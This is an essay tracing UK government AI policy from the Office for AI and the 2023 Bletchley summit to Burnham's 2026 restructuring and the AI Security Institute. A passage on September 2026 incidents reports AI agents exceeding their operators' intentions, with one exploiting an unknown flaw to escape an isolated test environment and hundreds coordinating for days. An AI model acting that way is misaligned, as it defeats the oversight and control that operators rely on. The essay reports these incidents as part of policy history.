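| Foundation Model Taskforce, later the Frontier AI Taskforce | April to November 2023 | DSIT's head of digital regulation, then Hogarth | DSIT |
| AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, representing the prime minister | The prime minister, with DSIT's staff |
| AI Safety Institute | From November 2023 | Hogarth, as chair | DSIT |
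| Central AI Risk Function | By November 2023 | Not named | DSIT |

Nothing suggests that Hogarth reported to the Office. Cannicott was a deputy director, and it was Emran Mian, a director general two grades above him, who explained the institute to MPs. Sunak was also closely involved. He decided to hold the summit and, at its end, announced that nine AI companies had agreed to let governments test new models for extreme risks before release.

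Clifford described the summit's other results to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023). All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They also commissioned a scientific report from a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Donelan chaired the ministerial session that China attended, and Sunak chaired a separate one on security for a smaller group of countries. Clifford acknowledged that neither the declaration nor the companies' agreement was legally binding.

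The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, which took over its research and testing. According to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the taskforce's other work, finding uses for AI in public services and building British capability, stayed in DSIT's policy teams. Mian told MPs that government needed its own testers because companies should not be "marking their own homework" and might be in a rush to sell. The science of testing was also young enough to justify public money.

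This was a change of direction, and ministers admitted part of it. When the chair of the Lords committee, Baroness Stowell, told Camrose that the government had moved to "safety first" since the white paper, he replied, "I do acknowledge that." He said the difference was in tone and that the white paper's content had always included safety. Its principles did include safety, but his answer understates the change in staff and money. The government had no dedicated team for testing frontier models in March, but by November it had one with funding promised until the end of the decade.

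### Money for testing and money for regulators

Sanchez-Graells (2023) argued in *What's the rush* that funding and practical power were going to bodies outside the system of regulators that the white paper relied on. In his view, the white paper amounted to "doing nothing". He accepted that a taskforce could be worthwhile, but not while regulators were short of resources. He also objected to how the government was setting up the taskforce. Hogarth had invited people to get involved through a Twitter post and a Google form, which Sanchez-Graells thought was a risky way to begin spending up to £100 million.

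Camrose told peers that the institute would receive about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or £400 million in total. Three weeks earlier, Mian had given MPs a lower rate of £100 million over two financial years and said funding would continue at that level. When Baroness Harding asked for the budget of the central risk function, which was supposed to help regulators, Greenhalgh did not know it and offered to write to the committee.

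In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators prepare. Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke reported in *Rishi bides his time on AI* that as many as 90 regulators could have to bid for it. An equal split among 90 would give each about £111,000, enough for one or two specialists for a year. Nearly £90 million went to research hubs at the same time.

Legal powers were a harder problem than money. The Bishop of Leeds asked Camrose what regulators could do to make companies take part in safety tests before releasing a model. Camrose said it depended on the sector, and that if a company refused without breaking an existing rule, that would be evidence that the government needed to regulate. There was therefore no general way to require a test. Greenhalgh argued that voluntary agreements let the institute start work immediately, while a new law would take a long time. That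 is a good argument for the first months of a new body, but it gets weaker the longer the government relies on companies' goodwill.

Donelan gave MPs a similar answer on 13 December 2023, saying that every government would "have to legislate eventually" but that acting too soon could stifle innovation and produce bad law.

Critics wanted different things. In early 2024 the Lords committee complained that ministers were focusing too much on AI safety and neglecting AI's benefits. DSIT publicly rejected its findings. Four days later, on 6 February, the committee's chair asked Donelan why, and she replied that the two sides had much in common (UK Parliament transcript). In its formal reply, *Government Response* (2024), DSIT again defended its "pro-innovation" approach as the way to gain the economic and social benefits of language models.

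### The February 2024 response

Donelan published the government's response to the consultation on 6 February 2024, more than seven months after it closed. The response kept the five principles unchanged, and regulators would still apply them without new law. She asked regulators to publish their plans by the end of April. She had already written to some of them individually, including the communications regulator in *Letter from DSIT Secretary of State to the Office of Communications*. A new steering committee would help coordinate the regulators, and DSIT was recruiting a team to watch for risks across sectors.

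The government's position on legislation had moved slightly. In 2022 Dorries's department could not rule out legislation. Donelan now said AI would "ultimately require legislative action" in many countries once governments understood the risks better. She was considering "targeted binding measures" for the most advanced general-purpose systems, but set no test for when they would become necessary. Manancourt and colleagues concluded that the government was roughly where it had been ten months earlier. They also quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warning that a law would take at least a year to pass and that delay could leave Britain "powerless" to prevent harm.

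The policy for most uses of AI stayed much the same across the three documents, under both Dorries and Donelan. The firmer language on future law applied mainly to frontier systems, where the taskforce and summit had changed the government's priorities.

### How the Office ended

DSIT probably absorbed the Office between late June and early November 2023. Cannicott and the AI Council's secretariat were still using the Office's name in June. On 8 November, Clifford praised the "AI policy directorate within DSIT" to MPs, and at the Lords hearing on 28 November, both Cannicott and Greenhalgh had titles in that directorate.

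Donelan made the change public alongside the response on 6 February 2024, telling Parliament that DSIT would "no longer maintain the branding of a separate 'Office for AI'" because AI had become central to the department's work (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 6th February 2024*, 2024). The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit on the same day.

Donelan's explanation is plausible, since DSIT had far more people working on AI by then than the Office had ever had. Computer Weekly (2023) gave a less flattering account, quoting an anonymous former adviser to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation who said the Office had been "struggling to gain any traction with the government". One unnamed source from a neighbouring body is weak evidence, but the remark fits what happened in 2023, when Sunak gave the government's most prominent AI work to a new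 taskforce with an outside chair rather than to the existing Office.

The merger also divided the old head's work. Greenhalgh was deputy director for AI regulation, which covered the white paper. Cannicott told the Lords committee that he was deputy director for AI capability, although its witness list gave his area as "AI Enablers and Institutions". He spoke mainly about the institute and explained that its tests would give government an independent view of models that only companies had been able to assess. The Cambridge centre's later profile still describes him as leading the Office as deputy director for AI capability before his promotion to interim director.

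## Who took over the work after the Office closed, 2024 to 2026

Labour won the general election of July 2024, five months after Donelan retired the Office's name. Keir Starmer's government kept DSIT, so the officials who had taken over the Office's work stayed there under new ministers. In July 2026 Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and moved AI strategy to the centre of government.

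### Kyle, Clark and the Action Plan

Peter Kyle became secretary of state at DSIT in July 2024, with Feryal Clark as junior minister for AI and digital government. Kyle put economic growth first. He soon asked Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had represented Sunak at the Bletchley summit, to draw up a plan, and Starmer launched it as the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025. The government agreed, in full or in part, to all 50 of Clifford's recommendations. These included increasing publicly owned computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030 and creating "AI growth zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity connections sooner.

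Khareghani's team had drafted the National AI Strategy, but this time an outsider, Clifford, did the drafting. He then advised Starmer on AI until the summer of 2025.

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers, such as AI that helps people build weapons or commit crimes, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to test advanced models, so its main work changed little.

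Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a September 2025 reshuffle, and Kanishka Narayan took over AI from Clark. They continued with the Action Plan, and Kendall also proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could try out AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. Her firmest action on harm came in January 2026. After people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women, she brought into force an offence of creating such images without consent. The offence fitted the Conservatives' approach of regulating the uses of AI.

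### The top AI official rises two grades

Cannicott stayed on as an official and became interim director for AI Opportunities, one grade above the post he held when he ran the Office. The title suggests he helped carry out Clifford's plan. Ollie Ilott, former director of the AI Safety Institute, became interim director general for AI in August 2025.

Ilott was therefore two grades above Khareghani, who had been the most senior official clearly working on AI full time. By 2025 AI alone justified a director general. The higher grade gave Ilott directors to manage and easier access to ministers and permanent secretaries, but ministers still decided policy.

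Prime Minister Keir Starmer also had his own adviser. Jade Leung, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, succeeded Clifford, an investor, in that role and kept her post at the institute. Her main experience in government was in testing AI models.

### Burnham divides up DSIT

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within days announced the end of DSIT, which Sunak had created less than three and a half years earlier. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office. These responsibilities now belong to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), which combines No. 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office.

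Inside the OPMC, Burnham set up an AI Taskforce to direct the government's AI strategy and carry it out. Three people could be said to lead it:

- **Narayan** is the minister in charge. In the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), the government announced that he would "lead the Taskforce".
- **Patrick Vallance** is its chair. He was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and had been science minister until the change of prime minister.
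- **Ilott** runs it as the senior official, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

Ilott's job is the closest to Khareghani's, though it is at a much higher grade and carries the prime minister's name. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, while Vallance reports directly to Burnham. Ministers said they had modelled the Taskforce on the pandemic-era Vaccines Taskforce, which they praised for its clear accountability to the prime minister. The new body's accountability is less clear because it has two reporting lines.

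Narayan's promotion is easy to overstate. Britain had had a minister for AI since Camrose took the title in 2023. Ball (2026) pointed out in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Narayan is the first to attend cabinet, but as a minister of state rather than a full member. He also works for two departments, the OPMC and the business department, much as the Office for AI once belonged to two.

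The rest of DSIT's AI work went elsewhere. Ministers did not publish a full breakdown until September, when Louise Haigh, Jonathan Reynolds and Lisa Nandy set it out in a joint letter. Haigh is the first secretary of state, based in the OPMC. The table combines the July announcements with the letter, as reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

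| Work | Where it went | Minister |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | AI Taskforce, in the OPMC | Narayan |
| Use of AI in the civil service | OPMC | Narayan and Haigh |
| AI Security Institute | OPMC | Narayan and Haigh |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure; semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Reynolds, with Narayan |
| Digital government, cyber security, digital skills and online safety | DCMS | Nandy |
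| The government's AI incubator, a team that builds AI tools for public services | DCMS | Nandy |
| AI Economics Institute | Shared by the OPMC and the Treasury | Not named |

The July announcement did not reassign responsibility for the white paper's system of principles and sector regulators. In practice, Narayan answered MPs' questions about AI regulation, writing from the Cabinet Office.

Leung left her two full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and security adviser to the Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course". The post, part of Burnham's design for the Taskforce, fell vacant about ten weeks after he announced the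 design.

### The case for the change and the objections

Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, gave the government's main reason on 21 July, saying that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy". By this reasoning, giving them their own department kept them apart from the industries and services that would use them. Caroline Dinenage had used a similar argument in 2020 to defend shared responsibility for AI. Burnham applied this argument to growth and digital services but did the opposite with strategy and safety, which he brought closer to himself.

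DSIT also had faults that could justify a change. Ball quoted Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, who listed low morale, "perpetual restructuring" and slow progress on important policies. But the repeated restructuring is also a reason to doubt that another one would help.

Critics objected first to the disruption. Ball cited the Institute for Government, which had praised the way Sunak created DSIT, among those worried about the practicalities of taking it apart. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported that an urgent question in the Lords put ministers under pressure to explain what would happen to funding and strategy for AI and science. A consultant who works with the government told Ball in July that he expected to get nothing done before September or October. On 11 September, according to Koopman, a "small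 number of policy areas" still had no department and some staff did not know where they would work.

A more lasting problem is that no one may have an overview. Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service, pointed out how many departments now handled part of AI policy. Ball added that it was unclear how much of this Narayan would oversee from day to day. The Digital Service had relied on the Cabinet Office's authority to make reluctant departments cooperate, and it now belongs to DCMS, which has much less authority. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, expected that people in the field would have to speak to three times as many officials as before. She also thought a quieter period might be welcome after six years of grand announcements.

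The objection about disruption will fade as staff settle in. The objection about coordination is stronger, because the Office for AI had the same difficulty with two parent departments and there are now at least three. The Office lacked a prime minister willing to settle disputes. On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The Lords Liaison Committee had asked for one in 2020.

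### The summer's incidents and the November letters

Safety took up much of the new team's first months. On 7 September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had gone beyond what their operators intended. One agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported incidents. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings.

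Narayan said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He cited £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving agents.

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" how far this would go, but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", with no reliable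 evidence that these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Some of their evidence came from the institute's own tests. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that the length of the hacking and security tasks AI could complete alone had once doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster.

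Burnham read out two passages the next day to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees and now includes Dinenage. He was less cautious than the directors had been, adding that the prospect of AI improving itself without people had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the institute, but the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), shows that they were Burnham's own.

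No. 10 published the institute's letter that afternoon. In the evening it published a second one, two pages long, from the prime minister to the committee: Burnham's *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). At the hearing he had proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
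- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute. He said his statement had come from its advice and from talks with other leaders and AI companies, some of which had told him that governments needed to intervene. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, noted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the principles echoed a report his committee had published twelve days earlier.

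### The promised law on the most powerful models

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim in vaguer terms and did not name a bill. Kyle left DSIT in September 2025 without publishing a bill, and there was still no such law in December 2026.

In a letter to Byrne on 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by early October the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

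Ministers then took a step towards compulsion through a different bill. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in mid-October they proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. No. 10's summary of the bill on 30 November listed tougher rules for essential services and data centres but not these powers.

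Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted much more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the law. For example, the government had no statutory right of access to models and no power to stop a dangerous one. The Bishop of Leeds had raised much the same problem with Camrose in 2023.

In early December ministers decided to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He told the BBC that most developers of these models are in the United States and China, and that a British law could lose the country access to their technology (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026; Constantin, *Reynolds says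 UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

His argument has some force against compulsory tests before release, since a company could launch its model in Britain later or not at all. It is weaker against a duty to report incidents, which need not delay a launch. It is also hard to reconcile with the October clause, which would give ministers the power to test foreign companies' systems without waiting for other countries.
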